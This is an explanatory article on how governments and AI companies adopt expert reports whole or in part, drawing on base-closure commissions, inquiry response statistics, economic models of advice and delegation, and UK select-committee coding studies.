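# Wholesale and selective uptake of expert reports by governments and AI companies

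## What it means to adopt a report whole or in part

Governments often ask specialists to report on difficult questions, through royal commissions, public inquiries after disasters, scientific panels or tax reviews. AI companies now receive similar reports from outside reviewers, which are independent organisations that examine a company's models, tests or risk reports. Recipients can usually do as they like with the advice. Some endorse all of it at once, while others choose the recommendations that suit them. Auditors, political scientists and inquiry staff have tried to record which of these happens, but their counts are comparable only if they use a few key terms in the same way.

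An *expert report* is a document in which appointed or independent specialists give findings, and usually recommendations, to a body that is free to ignore them. A *recommendation* is a separately stated action that the specialists ask someone to take. The *adopter* is the government or company that decides what to do with the report. In *wholesale uptake*, the adopter takes all or nearly all of the report as a block. In *selective uptake*, it decides on each recommendation separately, taking some and leaving others.

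American military base closures come close to a pure case of wholesale uptake. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, an independent commission recommended which bases to close or shrink. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015) sets out the rules. Once the president approved the list, it took effect automatically unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting all of it. Congress could not remove individual bases. In September 2005 President Bush approved that year's list, though he could have refused it or returned it for revision. A member of Congress proposed a resolution to reject the list, but the House Armed Services Committee advised against the resolution in *Disapproving the Recommendations of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission* (2005), and the whole list took effect.

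New Zealand's government, by contrast, adopted only part of its Tax Working Group's advice. The group spent 18 months reviewing the tax system, and the government replied in April 2019. Inland Revenue's *Government responds to TWG recommendations* (2019) lists the answer to each proposal in a table. Ministers endorsed the advice not to introduce a wealth tax or a land tax, and referred a possible tax on vacant land to another body for study. They decided to do no further work on a broad capital gains tax, the proposal that had dominated public debate.

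Experts sometimes object in advance to having only some of their recommendations adopted. *Analysis of H.R. 10* criticises a bill that took up only some of the recommendations of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It reports that John Lehman, a member of the commission, told Congress that the recommendations "are a whole system" and that leaving out important parts would make it hard for the others to work.

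### Four stages

A recommendation can pass through four stages: the adopter answers it, accepts it, implements it, and still has it in force some years later. Many disputes over whether a government "adopted" a report are about which stage to look at.

Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 does not oblige the government or anyone else to respond to an inquiry's recommendations or to explain a refusal, as the Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* notes. Inquiries have started to press for replies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* page asks each responsible institution to publish its planned steps and a timetable within six months. If an institution publishes nothing, the inquiry writes to ask for a response within a further three months, and then writes again.

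*Acceptance* is an adopter's formal statement that it agrees with a recommendation, and it has degrees. Australia's royal commission on aged care made 148 recommendations. According to *Why Royal Commissions so often fail to deliver reform*, in Pearls and Irritations, the government accepted 107 in full and 19 in principle, left 11 for further consideration, supported an alternative to four and rejected seven. The acceptance rate can depend heavily on how a researcher counts the responses between full acceptance and rejection. Britain's Fuller inquiry examined how hospitals and other institutions protect the bodies of the dead. In an interim reply, the UK government's *Fuller inquiry* update, ministers accepted 11 recommendations in full and 43 in principle and were still considering 21. The acceptance rate at that point was 15% or 72%, depending on whether acceptance in principle counts.

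*Implementation* means that someone has carried out the recommended action. British officials now record it separately from acceptance. The UK government's *Fuller Inquiry Recommendations Dashboard* (2026) lets users sort the items by the government's response or by delivery status. The UK government's *Implementation timeline for Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations*, which covers the 2017 fire in a London tower block, lists its first item as accepted "in principle" in one column and "in progress" in another. The separation is overdue, because ministers conceded in the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* that accountability for carrying out accepted recommendations had too often been insufficient.

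An Australian case shows how far implementation can fall short of acceptance. In February 2019 a royal commission into misconduct in banking, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, made 76 recommendations. The government vowed to implement all but one, according to Morningstar's *Hayne takes aim at banking sector 'greed'*. The main exception was a change to how mortgage brokers are paid. This was wholesale acceptance by any reasonable standard. Almost two years later, the government had yet to implement 44 of the 76 and had abandoned five key reforms, according to the University of Melbourne's *Ideology triumphs over evidence*.

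A minister can accept a report in one statement, but carrying it out takes many separate acts by different people. Hawkins, writing for the Australian parliament's library, noted that many of the banking reforms needed legislation, and each change to the law can stall or be weakened on its own. The magazine Inside Story charted the reforms and marked a group that the government had first promised in full and later replaced with weaker versions, while government press releases implied that nothing had changed. Delay also makes the gap between acceptance and implementation look larger. The University of Melbourne article, though hostile to the government, attributed part of the slowness to the pandemic, so some of the 44 items were late rather than refused when critics counted them.

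The fourth stage matters even when a recommendation calls for no change. Hayne's recommendation 1.1 was to leave alone lenders' legal duty to check that a loan is not unsuitable for the borrower. The law firm Hunt & Hunt listed it as accepted. Since accepting it was the same as implementing it, a tally from 2019 would have counted it as a success. But in September 2020, according to Banking Day's *Year 3 of Hayne brocade*, the treasurer announced a plan to remove the responsible lending obligations altogether.

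### Why an average cannot separate the two modes

Suppose ten reports contain ten recommendations each, and an adopter accepts half of the hundred recommendations. It could have accepted five reports whole and ignored the other five, or accepted five recommendations from every report. The acceptance rate is 50% either way, so a reader can't tell from the rate whether the adopter was choosing among reports or among recommendations.

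Published averages also don't show whether governments adopted a few reports whole or parts of many. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a study for the British think tank the Institute for Government, cites a review of 29 earlier inquiries which found that only 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, about a fifth, had been adopted. Governments could have reached that rate by adopting six average-sized reports in full and nothing from the other 23, or by adopting about a fifth of each report. In Australia, the Child Abuse Royal Commission's *Royal Commission releases implementation report* covered 288 recommendations from 67 inquiries and rated 48% as fully implemented.

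Wholesale and selective uptake differ in how much acceptance rates vary from one report to the next. Statisticians measure this variation with the intra-cluster correlation, here called the *clustering coefficient*. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, a methods paper, defines it as the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. Here, each report is a cluster, and each observation is whether the adopter accepted a given item. The coefficient is 0 when knowing whether one item was accepted doesn't help predict whether others in the same report were, and 1 when every report is either accepted in full or rejected in full.

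Write p for the overall acceptance rate, n for the number of items per report and r for the clustering coefficient. Score each item 1 if the adopter takes it and 0 if not. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and any two scores from the same report have covariance r times p(1 − p). Adding up the n scores of one report brings in n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the number of accepted items has variance np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), a paper on disease statistics, gives this expression for the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes that come in groups. Dividing by n² turns the number accepted into the share accepted:

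Variance of the share accepted per report = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

In the example, p is 0.5 and n is 10. If r is 0, the variance is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.16, so most reports would have between three and seven of their ten items accepted. Even modest clustering, at r = 0.2, raises the standard deviation to about 0.26. If r is 1, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, as when an adopter accepts five reports in full and nothing from the other five. An adopter that took exactly five items from every report would have no spread, which is more even than independent decisions would normally produce and corresponds to a slightly negative r.

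If the adopter has taken one item from a report, the chance that it has also taken any other given item is p + r(1 − p), where r is the coefficient. In the example, that chance is 50% when r is 0, 60% when r is 0.2 and 100% when r is 1.

Clustering also affects how much information a large count provides. Survey designers call the bracketed term in the formula, 1 + (n − 1)r, the design effect. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* describes it as the factor by which a clustered sample must grow to match the precision of a simple random one. In the example where r is 1, the factor is 10, so a hundred recommendations provide only as much information as ten independent decisions.

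### The measure on real replies

Few bodies publish replies broken down by report. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, did so in its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018), which examined ten inquiries. Eight of them made 620 recommendations in total, and the government accepted 45% outright, though the share varied widely between inquiries.

| Inquiry | Recommendations | Accepted outright | Accepted outright or in principle |
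|---|---|---|---|
| Mid Staffordshire (hospital care) | 290 | 69% | 90% |
| Harris (deaths of young people in custody) | 108 | 42% | 49% |
| Leveson (the press) | 92 | 0% | 0% |
| Baha Mousa (a death in army custody) | 73 | 0% | 99% |
| Morecambe Bay (maternity care) | 44 | 73% | 100% |
| Al-Sweady (alleged army abuses in Iraq) | 9 | 0% | 100% |
| Azelle Rodney (a police shooting) | 3 | 100% | 100% |
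| Litvinenko (a poisoning) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| All eight | 620 | 45% | 71% |

These reports differ too much in length for the simple formula to apply directly. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026), a paper on medical trials with single patients, gives an estimator of the clustering coefficient that allows for unequal groups: r = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W). B measures the variation between reports, W the variation within them, and k is an adjusted average of their lengths. For the eight inquiries, r is about 0.45 if only outright acceptance counts and about 0.65 if acceptance in principle counts too. Both values are well above zero, the value expected if each item were decided independently.

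Eight reports are a small sample, however, and the second estimate depends heavily on one of them. The government acknowledged the Leveson report in Parliament but, in the auditors' reading, gave no clear response to any of its 92 recommendations. Without Leveson, the second estimate falls from 0.65 to about 0.33. The auditors picked the ten inquiries to cover five departments evenly, so the inquiries are not a random sample of British practice.

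### What the coefficient leaves out

A high coefficient can arise even if nobody decided on a report as a block, because items in one report share authors, sponsors and timing, any of which can make them more likely to be accepted or rejected together. A minister who weighs every item separately may still accept nearly all of a careful, modest report, and a new government may drop nearly all of a report that its predecessor ordered. Timing alone can matter a great deal. During the seven years of the Grenfell Tower inquiry, Britain had five prime ministers and the responsible department had seven secretaries of state, as McKee and colleagues recount. Showing a block decision requires evidence about the decision itself, such as the all-or-nothing rule for base closures or a record of what ministers discussed.

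Counting recommendations also gives a trivial item the same weight as a major one. New Zealand's tax group made 99 recommendations, only two of them on capital gains tax, according to WBN's *Tax working group* (2019). A government that accepted all but those two would score 98% while rejecting the reform that the public had argued about for a decade. Another 13 recommended no change, which is easy for a government to accept.

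Partial action makes the tallies even less precise. When Australia's government responded in 2010 to a tax review led by its Treasury secretary, Ken Henry, a writer in the news site Crikey put uptake at 1.75 of 138 recommendations, giving partial credit for a company tax cut much smaller than the one proposed. Three years later the Australian Government's *A proud record of tax reform* put the number "acted on" at over a third. The time between the two counts explains some of the difference, but "acted on" is also a much looser test than implementation, and a government has good reason to prefer the looser wording.

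Some expert reports make no recommendations, so they have no acceptance rate. Two of the ten inquiries that the National Audit Office examined made none, including the Iraq Inquiry, which took seven years and considered 150,000 documents. The International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned survey of the science, also presents findings without policy recommendations. To measure the uptake of such reports, researchers have to look for their findings in later laws, speeches and company policies.

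## Models of when it pays to take the whole package

Economists and political scientists have worked out two situations in which an adopter does worse if it can reject parts of a report than if it must take all or nothing. In the first, advisers who expect the adopter to alter their proposals may give vaguer or less careful advice. In the second, some recommendations do harm unless others accompany them. Both arguments depend on conditions that many real reports don't meet. Without those conditions, being able to reject parts would seem to help the adopter, because it can still accept everything.

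### Why advisers shade their advice

Suppose a minister has to set a safety standard between 0 and 1. The best level, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, and only the minister's adviser knows x. The minister's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and x. The adviser would like a somewhat stricter standard, x + b, and the minister knows the bias b.

If the minister always did as the adviser suggested, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 who knew that the best level was 0.5 would suggest 0.6. A minister who knew this would subtract 0.1. The adviser, expecting that, would suggest 0.7, and the minister would then have to subtract 0.2. Because each would keep adjusting to the other, the adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that the adviser ends up reporting, in effect, only which of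 several intervals contains the truth.

With a bias of 0.1 there are two intervals, and the adviser can credibly tell the minister only whether x is below or above 0.3. The minister then sets the standard at the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that x is 0.3 wants a standard of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers 0.15 if x is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 if it is higher, and so has no reason to mislead the minister. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so "the best level is high" is a less precise message than "the best level is low".

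Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compares the adopter's options in this case. An adopter that ignores the adviser picks 0.5 and expects to lose 1/12. An adopter that commits in advance to the advice gets x + b every time and loses b². If the adopter listens and then chooses, each interval of length L adds L³/12 to the expected loss, and the total comes to:

Expected loss from listening = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

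Here N, the number of intervals, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Bias b | Ignore the adviser | Listen, then choose | Commit to the advice | Commit, with a cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Whenever the adviser's talk conveys any information, an adopter does better to commit to following the advice than to listen and then decide. Committing brings a small, known error but uses all of the adviser's knowledge. At a low bias of b = 0.01, an adopter that listens loses about 0.0033 and one that commits loses 0.0001. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser's talk conveys nothing, but committing is still better than ignoring the adviser until the bias passes about 0.29.

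The last column shows a limited promise, an idea Ottaviani takes from the economist Bengt Holmström. The adopter agrees to accept any proposal up to 1 − b. This always beats an unlimited promise, and at b = 0.3 it also beats ignoring the adviser. A government can do something similar by fixing a commission's terms of reference and then accepting whatever it proposes within them.

Such a promise is hard to keep, because once the adviser has proposed x + b, the adopter can work out x and would gain by subtracting the bias. Advisers who have seen an adopter do this will go back to vague reports. Ottaviani also models an adviser who is unsure whether the adopter will follow the advice literally or correct for the bias. If the two are equally likely and the bias is 0.1, the adviser exaggerates by 0.2. An adopter that then follows the advice literally loses 0.04, four times what it would lose under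 a firm promise.

Listening to advisers without delegating the decision to them carries a further risk, according to *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022). Advisers who expect to be ignored have no reason to study the question, and an adopter who expects uninformed advice is right to ignore it. Neither side can escape this outcome alone. Delegation avoids this risk because it has only one equilibrium outcome.

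*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the advantage of committing extends beyond the uniform case. An uninformed principal should hand the decision to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. So the argument for wholesale uptake is strongest where the adopter knows little and broadly shares the experts' aims.

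Laboratory subjects don't delegate as readily as this implies. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), 466 people played managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of three projects was best, and with some probability the two wanted opposite things. Managers who had to delegate let the worker choose from an average of 2.6 projects when the chance of conflict was 25%, but only 1.7 when it was 60%. Given a choice, managers often kept the decision and asked the worker for advice. That advice was more informative than the simplest equilibrium predicts, because workers mostly told the truth unless their interests conflicted with the manager's. Theory doesn't clearly favour delegation in this game, so keeping control was not necessarily a mistake. But the results suggest that the table overstates what real adopters lose by taking advice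 and keeping the decision themselves.

### Rules against amendment

Legislatures get much of their advice from their own committees. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987), Gilligan and Krehbiel asked why a majority in the US House of Representatives would vote for rules that stop it from amending committee bills. By the late nineteenth century the House was adopting special orders for particular bills, and some of these orders banned all amendments.

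In their model the committee can spend resources to find out what a policy would do. Under an open rule the House may change the bill, which is the same as the listening case and has the same formula. Under a closed rule the House must choose between the bill as written and the status quo. If the committee has studied the question, the House's expected loss under the closed rule is b² + 16b³/3. At b = 0.1 that is 0.015, about half the 0.031 of the open rule but more than the 0.010 of a full promise. The closed rule does worse than a full promise because the House can still reject the bill. When the status quo suits the House fairly well, the committee can't get its preferred bill through and has reason to be vague about what it knows. Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

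A closed rule also makes the committee more willing to study the question. At b = 0.1, the committee will become informed at a cost of up to about 0.053 under an open rule and up to 0.088 under a closed rule. If the cost is 0.07, it does the study only under the closed rule, and the House's loss is 0.015, compared with 0.083 under the open rule.

These gains shrink quickly as preferences diverge. Under the formulas, the House should choose the closed rule if b is below about 0.16. If b is between about 0.16 and 0.20, it should do so only if the committee would otherwise not study the question. Above about 0.20, it should keep the right to amend.

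An adviser can also offer a range of acceptable options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) models a proposer who doesn't know what a veto-holder will accept. Letting the veto-holder pick anything within a range can leave both sides better off than if the veto-holder described its preferences and the proposer then made a single offer. But when the proposer's best offer consists of two options with a gap between them, some veto-holders end up worse off.

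### Recommendations that need each other

The second argument for taking a whole report applies even if the advisers have no bias and hide nothing. Suppose a report makes two recommendations, that companies must report accidents and that a regulator must have staff to read the accident reports. The duty alone costs companies money and helps nobody, so its value is −1. The regulator alone has nothing to read, so its value is also −1. Together they are worth 3. An official who scores each recommendation separately against the present situation will reject both and lose that gain. An official who adopts one as a compromise will do worse than by adopting neither.

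If two recommendations are each worth −1 alone but 3 together, the gain from combining them is 3 − (−1) − (−1) = 5. Scoring each recommendation separately misses this gain. When John Lehman told Congress that the recommendations of the 9/11 commission were "a whole system", he was in effect claiming that this kind of gain was large.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out a general version of the problem in a 1956 article. An economy has to meet a whole set of conditions to work as well as it can, and they showed that if it can't meet one of them, meeting the rest is no longer generally the best policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* notes that when there are several flaws, removing one may not help, and adding another might. A standard example is breaking up a monopoly that pollutes, which lowers prices and raises output but also raises pollution. Without a pollution tax,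 the harm can outweigh the benefit. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) traces the article's history through the recollections of both men and of Harry Johnson, who encouraged its publication.

A government that can't pass one part of a report therefore has no guarantee that the rest is still good advice. The theory of second best doesn't show that the full package is good either, because experts design a package on assumptions about everything outside it, and those assumptions may be wrong. A report with ten recommendations has 1,024 possible subsets, and its writers will have considered only a few of them.

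Economists dispute how much weight the theory of the second best deserves. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when policymakers can reach neither the ideal nor the second-best outcome, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy under quite general circumstances. If he is right, an adopter that knows little about how recommendations interact should take each one that looks good on its own. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this argument because the effect of any single policy change depends on its context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the whole theory as the filling of "imaginary economic boxes". That complaint has some force for expert reports, since commissioners can easily assert that their proposals depend on one another and officials can rarely test the claim.

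Interactions between recommendations can also favour selective adoption. If two recommendations are different ways of doing the same job, each might be worth 2 alone but the pair only 1, because companies would have to comply with both. Most long reports probably contain some items that depend on each other, some that overlap, and many that are largely unrelated. An adopter that can identify the linked groups does best to decide on each group as a unit.

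Links between items also affect how candid the adviser is. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, analysed an organisation with two activities, each of which may raise or lower the return on the other. If each raises the other's return, letting the adviser control one leads the adviser to share better information about the other. If each lowers the other's return, sharing control makes the advice worse. A ministry could use the first result by letting an expert body run the reporting scheme while keeping control of the regulator's budget.

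### When picking is better

Many recommendations are separable, meaning that the value of each doesn't depend on which others are adopted. Suppose a report contains ten of these, seven worth +1 and three worth −1. Adopting all ten yields 4. An adopter that judges each one correctly with probability q can expect 7q − 3(1 − q), or 10q − 3, which is more than 4 if q is above 0.7. In general, when separable recommendations matter equally, choosing among them is better than adopting them all if the adopter's judgments of single items are right more often than the report's recommendations are. A finance ministry may well be accurate enough to choose among recommendations on taxes, while a health ministry may not be accurate enough to choose among recommendations on vaccine doses.

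The information argument weakens in the same way if advisers know less than the models assume. If an unbiased adviser's raw estimates were typically off by 0.3, an adopter who always followed them would lose about 0.09, more than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the advice. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, Dessein's result reverses when the adopter can limit the precision of the expert's information.

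Adopters also know things their advisers don't. A commission on hospital safety need not say which other services should lose money to pay for its proposals, but the government has to find that money. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that getting advice and then choosing freely can beat delegating the decision when the adviser sees only part of the problem or the decision-maker holds private information. They add that either approach can be better when the adopter doesn't know how far, or in which direction, the adviser's interests differ from its own.

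The loss formulas also leave out a democratic objection to accepting a report whole. A minister who promises to accept a report before reading it hands a public decision to commissioners whom voters did not elect and, unlike ministers, cannot remove. The promise may also bind the government on matters where citizens disagree about values rather than facts. Experts may know better than ministers how many deaths a regulation would prevent, but that gives them no special authority over how much the public should pay to prevent those deaths.

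### Political reasons to endorse everything

Governments may also accept reports whole for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. After a scandal, a minister who rejects three of seventy recommendations will have to defend those rejections, whereas full acceptance can be announced in one sentence. It also signals that the government takes the problem seriously when the public doubts that it does, and the burden of carrying out the recommendations comes later, often under another minister.

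Delegating a decision can protect the person who delegates it from blame. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point to experiments on delegation as a way of shifting responsibility. A minister who has followed an independent report to the letter can attribute an unpopular measure to its writers.

In the United Kingdom, short-term blame avoidance also strongly influences whether ministers appoint an inquiry after a crisis, as do media attention and the government's popularity. Inquiries can help governments learn, but they can also find ministers at fault and so threaten those ministers' survival in office. This evidence covers the decision to appoint an inquiry, not the response to its report. But it implies that the inquiries available for study don't come from a random sample of crises, and that the government may already have been looking for political cover when it commissioned them.

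A government or company that accepts a report mainly to avoid blame benefits as soon as it accepts, whatever happens afterwards, while one that wants the recommendations to work benefits only if it carries them out. Only later evidence on implementation, not acceptance rates, can distinguish these motives.

### The base-closure commissions

The American base-closure rounds, which began as a way out of a deadlock, put an all-or-nothing promise into law. In 1977 Congress required lengthy studies before any major domestic closure, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. No major closure took place in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2004), which also mentions the traditional reluctance of members of Congress to lose federal jobs at home.

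Congress settled on a procedure with a selective stage followed by a wholesale one. The secretary of defense first sends a list of proposed closures to an independent commission, which had nine members in 2005. The commission holds hearings, visits bases and may change the list, but only where a proposal deviates substantially from the military's long-term plans and the criteria set in law. Once the president has approved the list, Congress has 45 days to reject it as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019). If it doesn't, the Defense Department must begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

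Opponents of the list need both chambers to pass a resolution rejecting it, and a president who has just approved the list can veto that resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law sets a deadline for the armed services committees and provides a way to take the resolution from them if they miss it, so supporters can't avoid a prompt vote on the entire list by keeping the resolution in committee.

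The rule mainly addresses vote trading in Congress, rather than the problem of getting information from an expert, as in the advice models. Most members could gain from a leaner military as long as everyone gave up bases, but each had a reason to take their own district's base off the closure list. If amendments were allowed, members could trade votes to save one another's bases until little was left of the list. A single vote on the whole list prevents those trades.

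In 2017 the Defense Department estimated that the five rounds of base closures (1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005) together saved $12 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has doubted the department's figures, partly because the armed services had not recorded what their bases cost to run before the changes. The 2005 round aimed more at reorganising the military than at saving money. Its one-off costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of new construction. The office found that the savings estimates submitted for that round were too high by as much as 67%.

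The commission's final report had called the department's forecast of $49 billion in net savings over 20 years "vastly overestimated", because it counted savings from troops who would only move to other jobs. The list took effect anyway. The assistant secretary Lucian Niemeyer later said that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee costs during implementation, and that the department had deliberately used the round to pay for new facilities. The rule that kept members of Congress from rescuing their own bases also made it harder for them to stop unexpected spending.

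The procedure has remained rare even for base closures. The authority for a round is temporary and last expired in April 2006. The Defense Department asked for a new round every year from 2013 to 2017, and Congress, mindful of the costs of the 2005 round, refused each time. The department did not ask again in its 2019 budget. Base closures also suit the procedure unusually well. They are similar to one another, a commission can rank them mainly by military value, and they impose local losses for a shared gain. A report on child protection or financial regulation mixes new laws, spending, training and institutional reform, and few legislatures would agree in advance to accept or reject such a mixture as a whole.

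### What the models leave out

The standard case concerns a single number on a sliding scale, but most recommendations don't take that form. If the decision is yes or no and the adopter has no information of its own, a persuasive recommendation can produce the same result as handing over the decision, and a promise to obey adds nothing. When a report covers many subjects, the adviser can't discuss them all equally well. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) models an adviser who can communicate about only a limited number of issues. In most versions of the model, the adopter gains by announcing in advance a set of actions from which the adviser may choose freely.

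Most of these models also have one adviser whose knowledge is fixed, while commissions have several members who may disagree. Arve and Honryo (2025), in *Delegation in Teams*, find that the best person to put in charge of an informed team depends partly on how close that person's preferences are to the other members', because colleagues communicate better with someone who wants similar things. What experts choose to learn also depends on who will decide. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with full authority learns only about their own preferred action, while one who must persuade someone else can have reason to gather information that is equally useful to both sides.

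The models also don't explain how the adviser is chosen. Governments usually appoint their own commissions, so they can choose members whose views they share. That lowers b, which makes wholesale uptake look wise according to the table above. But a government that picks agreeable experts may also be picking people who know little that it doesn't already know. High acceptance would then reflect careful selection more than trust in expertise.

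Finally, accepting advice and acting on it are the same event in these models. The minister sets the standard at the advised level and the loss follows at once. A real cabinet can accept seventy recommendations and then let departments drop the expensive ones, so that it selects from the report without having to give a reason for any refusal.

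## Counts of official replies to recommendations

Researchers who want to know whether a government adopts reports whole or in part usually start with its written replies. Britain has many of these because the government responds in writing to reports by select committees, which are groups of MPs or peers who examine a department or a subject. Researchers list every recommendation in a report and code the passage of the reply that answers it. The codes record whether the government accepted a recommendation, not whether it carried it out.

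### How researchers code a reply

*Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton's study of House of Commons select committees for the Constitution Unit at University College London, became a model for later work. Thomas Caygill adapted its scheme in *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, which covers all 20 full post-legislative scrutiny inquiries between 2005 and 2017. These inquiries check whether an existing Act does what Parliament wanted.

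Caygill took the recommendations from the end of each report, kept those aimed at central government, and split any that asked for several things into single actions, which gave 504. Each action received one grade for its strength and another for the government's answer. A second round of coding covered every report, and people outside the research team coded a sample.

Replies score from 1 to 5, and a recommendation that got no reply scores 0. Full acceptance scores 5. Agreement in principle scores 4, as does an offer to reach the same goal another way. A reply that the idea needs further consideration scores 3. Dodging the point or calling the recommendation unnecessary counts as partial rejection and scores 2. A plain refusal scores 1. Some governments reply that they have "noted" a recommendation, which would normally score 3.

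Coders have to use judgement because most replies are in prose. Replies to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, are easier to code because they state whether the government agrees with each recommendation.

One of Caygill's rules can make governments look more receptive than they are. A reply scores 5, a full acceptance, if the government claims it is already doing what the committee asked. A committee can therefore hear in evidence what a department is planning, recommend it, and get a full acceptance without having changed anything. Counts can also miss influence when a government rejects a recommendation and later carries it out. Caygill cites work by David Hawes on such cases.

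### Larger requests do worse

Russell and Benton coded reports that seven committees published between 1997 and 2010, and interviewed 56 people, including committee chairs and civil servants. According to Caygill's summary, governments formally accepted 40% of the recommendations clearly aimed at them. They implemented about 44% of those whose outcome Russell and Benton could measure. The higher implementation figure fits Hawes's point about late conversions but doesn't prove it, because the two percentages cover different sets of recommendations.

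Russell and Benton also graded the change each recommendation would require as little or none, medium, or large. Governments were more likely to reject recommendations for bigger changes, and more likely to accept those to disclose information or issue guidance.

Caygill found the medium class too broad, because it grouped a request for more money with a request to amend an Act. Caygill split the class in three and separated "no change" from "small change", which produced a six-step scale.

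| Strength | What the committee asks for | Accepted in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Support for an existing policy or law | 64% |
| Small | Information, guidance, a review | 53% |
| Medium (a) | A pilot, training, more money, use of existing powers | 44% |
| Medium (b) | A change of policy, new regulations, minor amendments to an Act | 27% |
| Medium (c) | Substantial amendments, repeal of particular clauses | 17% |
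| Large | A new law, or repeal of all or part of an Act | 0% |

Over the last four rows, the share of recommendations that the government rejected at least in part rises from 35% to 43%, 77% and 85%. The last row contains only seven recommendations, so it adds little by itself, but the share also rises steeply in the rows above it. Across the first five rows, the odds of acceptance fall by roughly 40% with each step up the scale.

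The government accepted 39% of the 504 recommendations in full or in part, rejected 36% at least in part and did not answer 10%. Most of the rest got lukewarm or mixed replies. The 39% is close to Russell and Benton's 40%, but it depends heavily on what committees chose to request. About 41% of the recommendations called for little or no action, and the government accepted more than half of those. Acceptance of the others works out at roughly a quarter.

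Two committees can therefore have very different acceptance rates even if the government treats them alike. If one committee made four small requests for every medium (c) request, and another did the reverse, the rates in the table imply that the first would have 46% of its recommendations accepted and the second 24%. A fair comparison of committees, departments or governments by acceptance rate requires grading the requests first.

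### What the regression adds

Strong recommendations might fail for some other reason, such as coming mostly from committees that the government distrusts. To separate such factors, Caygill used an ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each level j of the reply scale, the model takes this form:

log [ P(reply at level j or lower) / P(reply above level j) ] = θⱼ − (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

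Each x is a factor, such as the strength of the request, and each β is the effect of that factor. The thresholds θ mark the boundaries between adjacent types of reply. A negative β means that replies move towards rejection as the factor increases. The model assumes that a factor changes the odds by the same proportion at every boundary, so a stronger request would reduce the odds of full acceptance and the odds of avoiding outright refusal by the same proportion.

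Four factors stood out among the 16 in the model:

| Factor | Effect on the reply | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger request | Towards rejection | 0.001 |
| Committee chaired by an opposition MP | Towards rejection | 0.05 |
| Joint committee of both Houses | Towards rejection | 0.1 |
| More committee sittings when the Act first went through the Commons | Towards acceptance | 0.1 |

Of these findings, only the one on strength is secure. With 16 factors and a 10% threshold, one or two would appear significant by chance even if none had any effect. The joint-committee result comes from one inquiry into terrorism law, and Caygill attributes it to the sensitivity of the subject.

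An ordinary regression also ignores clustering within reports. Caygill's reports average 25 items each, so at a clustering coefficient of only 0.2 the 504 replies would contain about as much information as 85 independent ones. This matters most for characteristics of the committee or the Act, which have at most 20 separate values in the data, and less for a recommendation's strength, which varies within a single report.

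The results did not support some of Caygill's expectations. Recommendations about Acts that had split the governing party or prompted a Commons vote were not rejected significantly more often. Neither were requests for legislation, or for guidance and disclosure, once the model controlled for a recommendation's strength. But the strength scale already places guidance and disclosure near the bottom and new laws at the top, so the model can hardly separate the effect of a request's type from that of its strength.

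Committees may ask for less because they expect the government to refuse stronger recommendations. Caygill interviewed five committee clerks, the officials who help to draft the reports, and they confirmed that members sometimes consider how the government will respond. They said recommendations were also mild because members from different parties settle on wording that all can support, and sometimes because the evidence was too thin to justify a firm demand. Every report in the sample was unanimous. The clerks also said that a committee will still make a recommendation it considers important even when it expects a refusal. If committees do hold back, acceptance rates overstate their influence, because the reports omit requests that ministers would have refused.

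The table shows lower acceptance rates for larger requests. This suggests selective uptake, because a government that accepted reports whole would accept the large requests along with the small ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, since governments could produce the same pooled percentages by accepting modest reports whole and refusing ambitious ones.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

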